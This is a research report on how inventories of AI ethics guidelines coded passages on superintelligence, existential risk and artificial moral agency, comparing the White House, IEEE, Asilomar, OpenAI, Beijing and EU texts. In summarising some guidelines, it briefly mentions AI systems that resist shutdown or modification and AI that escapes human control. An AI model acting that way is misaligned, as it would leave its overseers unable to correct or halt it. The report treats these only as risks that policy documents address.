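# How inventories of AI ethics guidelines coded long-term risk and artificial moral agency

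## Guidelines, inventories and the terms used to count them

An AI ethics guideline is a non-binding document setting out how an organisation thinks people ought to develop or use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups published dozens of them between 2016 and 2019, under titles such as "principles", "charter" and "declaration". Several research teams collected these documents, sorted their contents into categories and reported how many documents covered each category. This report calls such studies "inventories", although they are also known as scoping reviews, mappings or overviews.

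An inventory condenses thousands of pages of guidelines into a one-page table. Its compilers have to assign each passage to a row or leave it out. This applies to passages on machines more intelligent than people, on human extinction, and on machines that might have duties or rights of their own.

### Why guidelines multiplied

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 guidelines, 88% of which were published after 2016. By then machine learning was being used in hospitals, transport and factories, and the public worried that it would take jobs, that malicious people would misuse it, that it would discriminate, and that nobody would answer for its decisions. In response, the European Commission, the OECD, Singapore and the British House of Lords each set up an expert committee, and these committees wrote reports and guidance. Google and SAP published their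 own principles in 2018.

Fear of harm was only one motive for issuing guidelines. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, distinguish six: a sincere wish to do good, competitive advantage, internal planning, influence on law and politics outside the organisation, and the wish to appear responsible or to appear a leader. Mexico's national strategy fits the last well, since its drafters took pride in Mexico being among the first ten countries to have one. Schiff and colleagues concede that they have no systematic way to tell an issuer's real motive from its stated one. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argues that industry guidelines serve to persuade legislators that self-regulation is enough.

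Which sector wrote the most guidelines depends on which documents an inventory includes. Jobin and colleagues attributed 19 of 84 documents to companies and 18 to government agencies; adding intergovernmental bodies brings the public total to 26. Schiff and colleagues examined 88 documents from 2016 to July 2019 and attributed 50 to the public sector, 20 to the private sector and 18 to non-governmental organisations. The most likely reason for the difference is that Schiff and colleagues included national AI strategies, many of which are broad policy plans with a substantial discussion of ethics. Both collections lean towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom account for more than a third of the 84 documents, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies.

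### Why researchers began to count

By 2018, even specialists found it hard to keep track of AI ethics guidelines. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society recalled in the center's *Q&A* (2020) "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day" and feeling the need for "some kind of yardstick". The same terms kept recurring, but she could not tell how similar the documents were. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, called the problem "principle proliferation" and warned that the number of principles would confuse the people they were meant to help.

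One response was to list the guidelines. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch opened a public directory in 2019, and by April 2020 it held more than 160 documents, Haas and Gießler reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020). A list helps people find guidelines but doesn't show whether their issuers agree. The Harvard work was driven by the question Hilligoss (2019) posed in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, whether the documents were wildly divergent or had enough in common to suggest that shared norms were emerging. Answering it meant comparing their contents, and a team comparing dozens of documents of very different lengths more or less has to count.

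The three best-known inventories came from Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich, a team at Harvard, and Hagendorff, who worked alone at the University of Tübingen. The Harvard team produced a draft covering 32 documents in June 2019, then published its results in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020). Hagendorff called the study a "comprehensive evaluation" in the abstract of the preprint (2019) but "semi-systematic" in the published article, which is a fairer description because the study never set out to cover every guideline.

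| Inventory | Date | Documents | Categories | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | June 2019 (preprint) | 84 | 11 principles | To determine whether global agreement is emerging on the principles of ethical AI and on how to put them into practice |
| Fjeld and colleagues | January 2020 | 36 | 8 themes, made up of 47 principles | To compare prominent documents side by side and find trends |
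| Hagendorff | February 2020 (preprint March 2019) | 22 | 22 issues | To compare guidelines, point out overlaps and omissions, and examine whether AI practice follows them |

The difference in aims matters for rare subjects. A team seeking agreement looks for what many documents share, so it has little use for a subject that five issuers treat at length and the rest ignore. Of the three, only Hagendorff made omissions part of the stated aim.

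### From a sentence to a count

The general method is content analysis. Danielle Berkovic describes it in a textbook chapter as more than counting words: the researcher sorts a large body of text into a small number of categories according to meaning. For an inventory the work comes down to five steps, and one invented sentence is enough to follow it through all of them:

"Developers should prepare for AI that surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control."

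Imagine that this sentence stands in the closing chapter of a forty-page guideline on robots and AI, issued by a society of engineers.

To find documents, a team compiling an inventory searches online for phrases such as "AI principles", checks lists that other people have compiled and follows up references. It then applies rules about what to keep, usually based on language, date, type of issuer and subject. Hagendorff, for example, excluded guidelines that were about robotics, big data or algorithms and not specifically about AI. A strict reading of that rule excludes the engineers' guideline before anyone has considered what the sentence in it means.

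Guidelines vary greatly in length. Hagendorff counted 75 words in Microsoft's principles and 108,092 in the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. A team can code the whole document or only the part where the issuer lists its principles. Coding only the list takes less work and makes a long report easier to compare with a web page, but it leaves out material elsewhere in the document, such as a closing chapter about the future.

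A code is a label that a researcher attaches to a passage so that similar passages can be counted together. Some teams start from a fixed list of codes, while others draw up codes as they read the texts, which is called inductive coding. An inductive coder could defensibly label the engineers' sentence "superintelligence", "human control" or, because of the word "prepare", "precaution". A coder whose fixed list has no entry for advanced AI must pick the nearest label or skip the sentence. Researchers may also set an inclusion threshold, a rule for how much a document must say about a subject before it counts. Hagendorff marked an issue only where a guideline discussed it explicitly in one or more paragraphs, so a single sentence in a forty-page document would not count. The exception was for documents so short that they contained only brief mentions.

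**Merging codes into categories.** A table with hundreds of rows is hard to read, so the team groups related codes under broader headings. Suppose the coder chose "precaution" for the sentence about advanced AI. Jobin and colleagues place that code under "non-maleficence", the duty to do no harm, together with "safety", "security", "harm" and "prevention". The sentence is still in the data, but it now shares a heading with passages on data security and bodily injury, and readers can't tell from the heading that it includes advanced AI. If the coder had chosen a different code, the sentence could have ended up in another category.

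Inventories usually count documents, so a guideline counts once for a category whether it contains one relevant line or a whole chapter. If a guideline has a paragraph on protection against hackers, it already counts under non-maleficence, and removing its sentence about advanced AI would not change the published figure.

These choices are defensible. A team that wants to know whether companies and governments agree on privacy has no particular reason to include a row for superintelligence. But someone who later uses the table to answer a different question cannot tell from a missing row alone whether the issuers wrote nothing on a subject or the team coded what they wrote under another heading.

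### Superintelligence, existential risk and "long-term" risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as reading X-rays. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Many writers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* traces the reasoning to the statistician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design even better machines, which could do the same.

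An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and does not by itself imply such an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for danger also assumes that a superintelligent system would not be benevolent simply because it was intelligent. People who reject that assumption, or who think the problem can be solved, can look forward to superintelligence, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did. An AI system well short of superintelligence could also be a source of existential risk if it could help someone engineer a catastrophic pandemic.

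"Long-term risk" is much looser. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found four different scales mixed together:

- capabilities: whether the concern is with today's systems or with far more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or much later;
- certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative;
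- extremity: whether the focus is on harm of any size or on very large harm in particular.

The four often go together, but they don't have to. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present-day algorithms could leave inequalities that last for generations or never reverse. That would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability, with no AGI involved.

Confusing when a danger might arrive with how large it is has led people to argue past one another. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument, which rested on the size of the danger, did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

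A coder can make the same mistake. The engineers' sentence is plainly about superintelligence, since it mentions AI that surpasses human intelligence. It could also be read as being about existential risk, but AI that "escapes human control" might kill everyone or do something far less serious, and the sentence doesn't mention extinction. The sentence counts as "long-term" if the term refers to capabilities, but if it refers to time, a coder can't tell, because the engineers gave no date.

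### Responsible machines and wronged machines

The remaining terms concern the moral standing of machines. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that reason or behave morally. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions, or that could itself bear responsibility for what it does.

That definition covers a wide range, which the philosopher James Moor divided into four kinds in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them. An ethical impact agent is a machine whose use has moral consequences, such as a robot jockey. An implicit ethical agent has safe behaviour built into its design, like a good autopilot. An explicit ethical agent uses a formal method to work through moral considerations, such as estimating how much good each option would do. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can give reasons for them, as an ordinary adult can.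 It begins to make sense to blame the machine itself only if it is a full ethical agent.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can bear responsibility. Animals are the standard example. A dog can suffer, so people can wrong it, but it is not a moral agent, because it cannot justify its choices and does not answer for them as an adult does. Most philosophers who discuss the matter assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient.

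Whether a machine can be responsible for what it does is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it. The first question arises when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and the blame could lie with the maker, the owner, the person in the seat, or conceivably the car. The second arises when engineers consider switching off a system that might be conscious. Someone can consistently hold that machines will never deserve blame and that some of them might one day suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses responsibility for robots and rights for robots separately, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has separate headings for machine ethics and the moral status of machines.

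Legal personhood is a separate matter that is easily confused with both. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but nobody infers that it feels pain. The European Parliament considered a similar status for robots to settle civil liability, meaning who pays for damage. A guideline that rejects legal personhood for robots therefore leaves both moral questions open. Yet a team with a single code for "the status of machines" would apply it to that rejection, to a rule that only humans may take the blame, and to a plea not to build machines that can suffer.

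## What the guidelines said about superintelligence and existential risk

The engineers' sentence is invented, but several real guidelines contain something like it. The passages range from 38 words in the Beijing principles to seven pages in an IEEE draft. Some issuers wrote principles for developers to follow, others recommended particular steps, and others mostly described what people fear.

### The White House report

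The Obama administration addressed the subject in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. The report's introductory survey of the field includes about 450 words on "General AI", its term for AGI.

Most of the passage is description. The committee called General AI a "notional" future system and saw a "broad chasm" between it and the narrow AI of 2016. It then summarized the "intelligence explosion" argument, which goes back to Good. Some people feared that such an explosion would leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". A footnote added that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually, even after passing the human level.

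Only the last of the five paragraphs gives the committee's own verdict, that these fears should have "little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. It should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on more advanced systems. This reasoning holds only if work on present risks is good preparation for later ones.

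The committee had received 161 responses to a public request for comments, and they expressed opposing views. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of AGI, reprinted a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). A respondent from Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Bostrom listed four problems that he thought researchers could start on at once, including how to build a system with no incentive to resist being halted. The committee's call for research was broad enough to include such work, and MIRI found the result "very promising".

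The committee also agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. The officials who signed the covering letter thought it "very unlikely" within 20 years. These estimates are hard to reconcile with a survey the committee cited later in the same report, in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more.

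Prunkl and Whittlestone single out the report for treating "long-term concerns" and concerns about AGI as the same thing. A coder who labels the passage "long-term" therefore adopts the committee's assumption along with its wording.

### IEEE's chapter, which disappeared

Two months later IEEE, the engineers' association, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) as a draft for public comment. Separate committees wrote the chapters. One chapter, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", takes up seven of the 136 pages.

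The chapter's drafters organised it around four issues, each with "candidate recommendations":

- Unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. The committee wanted research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grow. Among its goals were systems whose reasoning operators can understand, secure environments for testing, and systems that do not resist when their operators shut them down or modify them.
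- Adding safety to a finished system may be difficult. Teams should therefore choose a method of development early on that will produce a system they can align with human interests.
- Researchers will face harder ethical problems as systems become more autonomous. Organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts, who would look again at a project if, for instance, a system began improving itself rapidly.
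- Future AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers should share safety work freely, but weigh the risks before disclosing other results.

The drafters illustrated the second issue with the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. This saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging attacks decades later. The committee concluded that a design choice made for good reasons can be very hard to reverse. It therefore asked for systems that are "safe by design", with monitors and restrictions only as a second line of defence.

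Much of this is more specific than anything in the White House report, and all of it is recommendation. The seven pages mention danger, very large impacts and a transformation that might not be positive, but never extinction or existential risk. A coder with separate codes for superintelligence and existential risk could apply the superintelligence code to almost every page, but would find it harder to decide whether the existential risk code applied.

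IEEE kept the chapter in the second version, of December 2017, but its summary of the document was more guarded. The *Executive Summary* changed the heading to "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence" and added "according to some theories" to the warning that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous. Explore AI Ethics (2017) listed the chapter title without the word "alleged".

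The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) omits the chapter on AGI. In the acknowledgements, the editors thanked three committees whose chapters they had left out "for timing reasons". The other two had written on autonomous weapons and on extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality. IEEE had planned to put every candidate recommendation to a vote before the final version, and the editors added that the missing chapters could still appear once they had passed review. This fits the timing explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the chapters on AGI and weapons were also harder to agree on than a chapter on, say, personal data.

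Two drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* include a chapter on superintelligence, but the final edition does not. An inventory's result for IEEE therefore depends partly on which version its compilers used.

### Five principles from Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California for AI researchers and people from industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of it. Of the 23 principles, the last five stand under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and together they come to 120 words:

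- **19, Capability Caution.** Since experts disagree, nobody should assume with confidence that the abilities of AI will stop at some particular level.
- **20, Importance.** Advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and deserves care and resources to match.
- **21, Risks.** Efforts to plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be "commensurate with their expected impact".
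- **22, Recursive Self-Improvement.** Strict safety and control measures must apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.
- **23, Common Good.** Only "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity can justify developing superintelligence, not the benefit of one state or organisation.

Each of these principles contains a "should" or a "must." The words "existential" and "superintelligence" each occur once, and "AGI" does not occur. Principle 21 covers any existential risk from AI, without specifying a date or a level of AI ability. Only the heading above it presents such risk as a longer-term issue.

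Principle 23 comes from the "common good principle" that Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which anyone who develops superintelligence must do so for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. The IEEE committee had quoted it with approval a month before the Asilomar conference. The Asilomar version is nearly the same but adds a clause about states and organisations. The overlap is not surprising, since Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the IEEE committee. Two documents can be counted separately in an inventory even though much of their thinking on a rarely covered subject came from the same few people.

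The organisers described how they drew up the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then argued over the wording, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list included only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

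The principles' many supporters did not all read them the same way. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Principle 19 as a statement of scientific caution but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman general AI might come very soon. Weld worried much more about job losses and about terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, read the same principle as a rule that engineers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do, and prepare for AI to become as capable as it possibly can.

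*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) collected more detailed objections to Principle 21 from six researchers and philosophers. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, objected to the word "commensurate", which could mean in proportion to the probability of the harm, to its size, or to the product of the two. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying that probability by the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 gives 75 expected deaths, but including everyone who might be born later could make the product large enough to outweigh almost anything else. Lin feared that such large numbers would mislead people about very remote risks.

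Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, objected on different grounds, arguing that attention should depend on how much good it can do, not on the size of the risk, because there may be little anyone can do about a very large one. Soares also thought the principle mentioned existential risk without giving the idea any content. Soares suggested replacing it with a warning about "enormous global accident risks" from machines that can learn and plan across many domains at least as well as people, and a call for research groups to trust one another enough that nobody would feel pressed to cut corners on safety.

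This replacement is more plainly about AGI than Principle 21 is, but anyone counting guidelines by searching for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "existential" would have missed it, because it uses none of the usual terms. The wording that the participants approved is vaguer but much easier to find with such a search.

### OpenAI's Charter and the Beijing principles

OpenAI published its Charter in the spring of 2018, and Clark (2018) described it as recent in testimony to Congress for the company that April. The Charter focuses on AGI more completely than any other document here. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", made it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and used the abbreviation twelve times in about a page of text.

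In a 92-word section headed "Long-term safety", OpenAI made two commitments. It would do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage others to adopt that research. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

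This principle is unusual because it binds only the company that wrote it. It also lets that company judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. The text mentions uses of AI that might "harm humanity" but doesn't use the words "superintelligence", "existential" or "extinction", so it belongs more clearly under AGI than under existential risk. OpenAI later moved away from its 2018 emphasis. Its 2026 principles mention AGI only twice, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

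The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* date from 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University and others endorsed them. The fifteen principles are grouped into research and development, use, and governance. The last governance principle, often cited as Principle 3.5, is titled "Long-term Planning".

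In the first of the principle's two sentences, the drafters encouraged "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. In the second, they asked for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. The text has the same formal status as the Asilomar principles but requires less. The drafters set no safety measures, took no position on how large the risks are and did not mention extinction. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that supports human thinking, so the research they encouraged covers more than machines that surpass people.

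Still, the drafters named AGI and superintelligence, which few issuers did. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) found the recently adopted OECD principles bland and the Beijing document more substantive, partly because it acknowledged these risks.

### From the text to a footnote in the EU guidelines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence issued a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. Both versions contain a short passage on potential longer-term concerns. The passage comes last in a list of critical concerns, after covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons, and is not one of the group's principles or requirements.

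In the draft, the experts called longer-term concerns speculative and acknowledged that their probability might seem very small from the standpoint of 2018, but said the harm or benefit could be very high. Their examples included artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. They wanted society to monitor such risks and invest resources in reducing the uncertainty about them. The experts had not agreed on how far the items in their list were real causes for concern, and asked the public for comments.

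In the final text, the paragraph has four sentences, and its examples have moved to a footnote. There the experts added superintelligence and "transformative AI" to the list and wrote that many people consider all of these things unrealistic. They replaced the call to invest resources with a call for regular assessments, arguing that the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. They kept the reference to "black swans", meaning very rare events with very large effects.

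Both versions are descriptive, with a mild recommendation, but they would look different to a coder. The draft mentions AGI in the main text, next to a request for funding. In the final guidelines, a coder who skips the footnotes sees only that there are "certain critical long-term concerns", without learning what they are.

### Two documents without such a principle

In April 2018 a House of Lords select committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which proposed five principles as the basis for a code on AI. None of them names AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. The closest is the fifth, that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. A superintelligent system that had escaped control would have that power, but so would an ordinary autonomous weapon.

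The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Université de Montréal launched in its final form in December 2018, does not name these subjects in its ten principles either. Its principle of prudence requires everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them. Extinction would be such a consequence, but the principles do not mention it, and a coder who credited the declaration with a position on existential risk would be reading that position into the text.

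### Which inventory read which document

The three inventories covered different sets of documents. Jobin and colleagues included the OpenAI Charter but not the Beijing principles, which came out about a month after they stopped collecting documents. Fjeld and colleagues included the Beijing principles but not the Charter. Hagendorff included both, and must have added the Beijing text while revising, since the preprint came out two months before the principles.

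The inventories also used different versions of the same documents. Hagendorff used the EU group's draft, which covers AGI in the main text, while the other two teams used the final guidelines, which put it in a footnote. Fjeld and colleagues used the First Edition of the IEEE document, which has no chapter on AGI. Hagendorff counted both the First Edition and an earlier draft that has the chapter.

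| Document | Passage on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report (2016) | Description and assessment, about 450 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016–2019) | Candidate recommendations, seven pages in the first draft; no chapter in the First Edition | Yes | First Edition | A draft and the First Edition |
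| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Five principles, 120 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Commitments by one company, 92 words under "Long-term safety" | Yes | No | Yes |
| House of Lords report (2018) | None among its five principles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Montréal Declaration (2018) | None among its ten principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2018 draft, 2019 final) | Description with a mild recommendation, one paragraph | Final text | Final text | Draft |
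| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | One principle, 38 words | No | Yes | Yes |

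## Jobin, Ienca and Vayena: eleven principles from 84 documents

Six of the guidelines described above have a passage on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, and Jobin and colleagues collected all of them except the Beijing principles. None of these subjects appears among the eleven principles they reported or the codes they printed beside each principle. They never mention AGI or superintelligence in their *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, and the words "existential risk" appear there only in the name of a research centre. The team published enough about its method to narrow down how it handled these passages.

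### How the team found its documents

No database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so the team adapted PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews in health research, and searched in four stages:

1. They went through four web pages on which other people had collected links. These gave 68 documents, of which 30 met the team's criteria and 27 remained after the removal of duplicates.
2. They entered six phrases into Google, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", in private browsing mode so that their own search history would not affect the results. The first 30 results for each phrase led to 13 new documents. Results 31 to 200 led to another 15.
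3. They followed up references in the documents they already had until nothing new turned up, a method called citation chaining. This added 17.
4. They watched for new publications until 23 April 2019 and added 12 more.

To qualify, a document had to deal with AI or a closely related topic, come from an institution rather than an individual, and express a preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers could read. Some issuers appear more than once. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has three annual reports in the collection, and IEEE has two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

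Two of the four link pages belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference. One covered national AI strategies and the other summarised policy resources. The institute campaigns on existential risk, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Any bias from these starting points should have brought in more guidelines on superintelligence. The 27 documents from the link pages include the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter, the White House report and the second IEEE draft, although the team did not record which page led to which document.

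### Which parts of the documents they read

The search therefore doesn't explain the missing subjects, but the next step may explain some of them. In a supplementary table, Jobin and colleagues named the part of each document that contains its guidelines. For the White House report they named the recommendations, but the passage on General AI is in the introductory survey of the field. For the EU expert group's guidelines they named the section on ethical principles, but the paragraph on longer-term concerns is in a separate list of critical concerns.

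For five documents, including the House of Lords report, the table has a note that the team considered only one section. The other entries have no such note, so the team may have read beyond the named part in some of them. If it read only the named parts, it did not code the White House and EU passages.

The remaining three documents are the Asilomar principles, the OpenAI Charter and the second IEEE draft. The team listed them without singling out any part, so the coders had plenty of text on advanced AI to read.

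### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

One researcher read the documents and tagged all relevant text, creating 3,457 codes along the way. The team later judged that 1,180 of these concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the codes into categories and grouped the categories. For the ethical codes, they took the categories from existing moral theory. This produced thirteen categories, and the team merged two of them into similar ones, leaving eleven, but did not name the two. Finally, the researchers checked the categories against the ethics literature and the particular judgements in the documents, adjusting one to fit the other.

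Only the first stage was therefore inductive. The second relied on moral theory, which supplies duties and values such as avoiding harm or respecting autonomy. Superintelligence is a kind of machine and extinction is an outcome, so neither could have become one of the eleven principles, however many guidelines discussed it. At most, either could have become a code listed under a principle, as discrimination is under justice and fairness.

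| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Codes merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | transparency, explainability, disclosure and five others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | fairness, non-discrimination, diversity, redress and twelve others |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | non-maleficence, security, safety, harm, protection, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity, non-subversion |
| Responsibility | 60 | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
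| Privacy | 47 | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | benefits, well-being, peace, common good and two others |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | freedom, consent, choice and four others |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | sustainability, environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

The table has 61 code names, so most of the 1,180 ethical codes must be either repeated uses of these names or finer labels that the team merged into them.

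No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five each appear in more than half. The study is best known for this "convergence". Jobin and colleagues qualified it, finding that issuers using the same word differed over how to interpret it, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

### The other 2,277 codes

The team judged that about two thirds of the codes, 2,277 in all, did not concern ethical principles. It sorted these codes too, and the supplement lists the themes under three questions. "What?" covers the effects of AI and technical matters such as data and testing. "Who?" covers groups such as developers, the military and policy makers. "How?" covers ways of putting guidelines into practice, such as whistleblowing and taxation. Jobin and colleagues published no document counts for these themes.

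A passage on superintelligence would fit best among the effects, which include eight themes headed "Risks": risks in general, malfunction, misuse and dual use (civilian technology with military or criminal applications), deception, discrimination, surveillance, manipulation, and arms races. None of these is about AGI, superintelligence, extinction or the long term. The researcher who tagged the IEEE draft may well have coded a paragraph as "superintelligence", and the team may then have filed that code under general risks, but no one outside the team can check this because the supplement lists only the themes, not the codes inside them.

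The two sets of codes were not clearly separated either. "Precaution" is a code under non-maleficence, but the supplement also has a theme called "Monitoring/Precaution" outside the ethical principles. If a researcher had applied the tag "precaution" to the engineers' invented sentence about preparing for AI that escapes human control, the sentence could have counted towards non-maleficence or towards a theme with no published count.

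### What "non-maleficence" absorbed

Of the eleven principles, existential risk would most naturally fall under non-maleficence. Jobin and colleagues reported that harm in the guidelines mainly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. They also listed less common meanings, including loss of trust, loss of skills, "radical individualism", and damage to infrastructure or to people's emotional state.

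Two items on that list sound closer to the subject. One is harm to "long-term social well-being", for which the team cited only the second IEEE draft. The phrase more likely comes from the draft's material on new ways to measure human well-being, which the team cited elsewhere, than from its AGI chapter. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, "long-term" here describes when the effects arrive, not how capable the AI is.

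The other is the danger that technological progress will outpace regulation. The team's source is a statement on AI in health by the Royal College of Physicians, a British medical body, although on its own the danger could be read as a warning about rapid advances towards AGI.

Advice about keeping control of AI systems could also fall outside non-maleficence. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl reviewed 82 of the same documents and nine more, and sorted their advice under the same principles and nearly the same codes. They put the need for humans to be able to interrupt a system or shut it down under "precaution", a code within non-maleficence. But they put a "termination obligation", a duty to end any system that is no longer under human control, under "remedy", which is part of justice and fairness. They put a request that companies tell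 governments how likely they are to reach particular milestones under "communication", which is part of transparency.

Ryan and Stahl read carefully and still spread closely related advice over three principles when using these categories. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena may have coded the same passages differently.

### Where the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter appear

Jobin and colleagues supported their descriptions of each principle with references to individual guidelines, which makes it possible to trace what they took from the two documents richest in material on advanced AI. In the published article they cited the Asilomar principles ten times:

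- under transparency, once, for the idea that openness reduces harm;
- under non-maleficence, four times, for deliberate misuse, cooperation across disciplines, the mitigation of risks, and arms races;
- under privacy, three times, for privacy as a right, for its connection with data protection and for its link with freedom;
- under beneficence, twice, for economic prosperity and for benefiting as many people as possible.

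Jobin, Ienca and Vayena wrote that many guidelines imply that some damage may be unavoidable, in which case people should assess, reduce and mitigate the risks. They cite six documents for the word "mitigated", including the Asilomar principles, a statement on AI in radiology and a World Economic Forum paper on preventing discrimination. The only Asilomar principle that mentions mitigation is Principle 21, on "catastrophic or existential risks". The article therefore probably did include the collection's clearest statement on existential risk, but only as a source for that one word.

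Jobin, Ienca and Vayena cited the OpenAI Charter five times, for industry standards, arms races, benefit to "humanity", avoiding concentrations of power, and minimising conflicts of interest. They placed the last three under beneficence. OpenAI wrote these commitments for a future in which somebody builds AGI, but all five citations omit that condition.

"Arms race" also covers two different fears. Principle 18 of the Asilomar list is about an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, while OpenAI meant a race between developers of AGI. The team added the sentence on arms races between the preprint and final publication. The preprint's supplement lists "arms race" among the risks outside the ethical principles, but the published article discusses it under non-maleficence.

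One code in the table does seem to come directly from Asilomar. "Non-subversion", an unusual word, is the title of Asilomar's Principle 17. According to the Future of Life Institute, the principle is that people should use the power that comes from controlling "highly advanced AI systems" to improve social and civic processes, not to subvert them. Jobin and colleagues gave no reference for the code, but Ryan and Stahl cited only the Asilomar principles for it. Ryan and Stahl gave only a minimum of references for each code, so another guideline might also use the word, but the matching title makes Principle 17 by far the most likely source.

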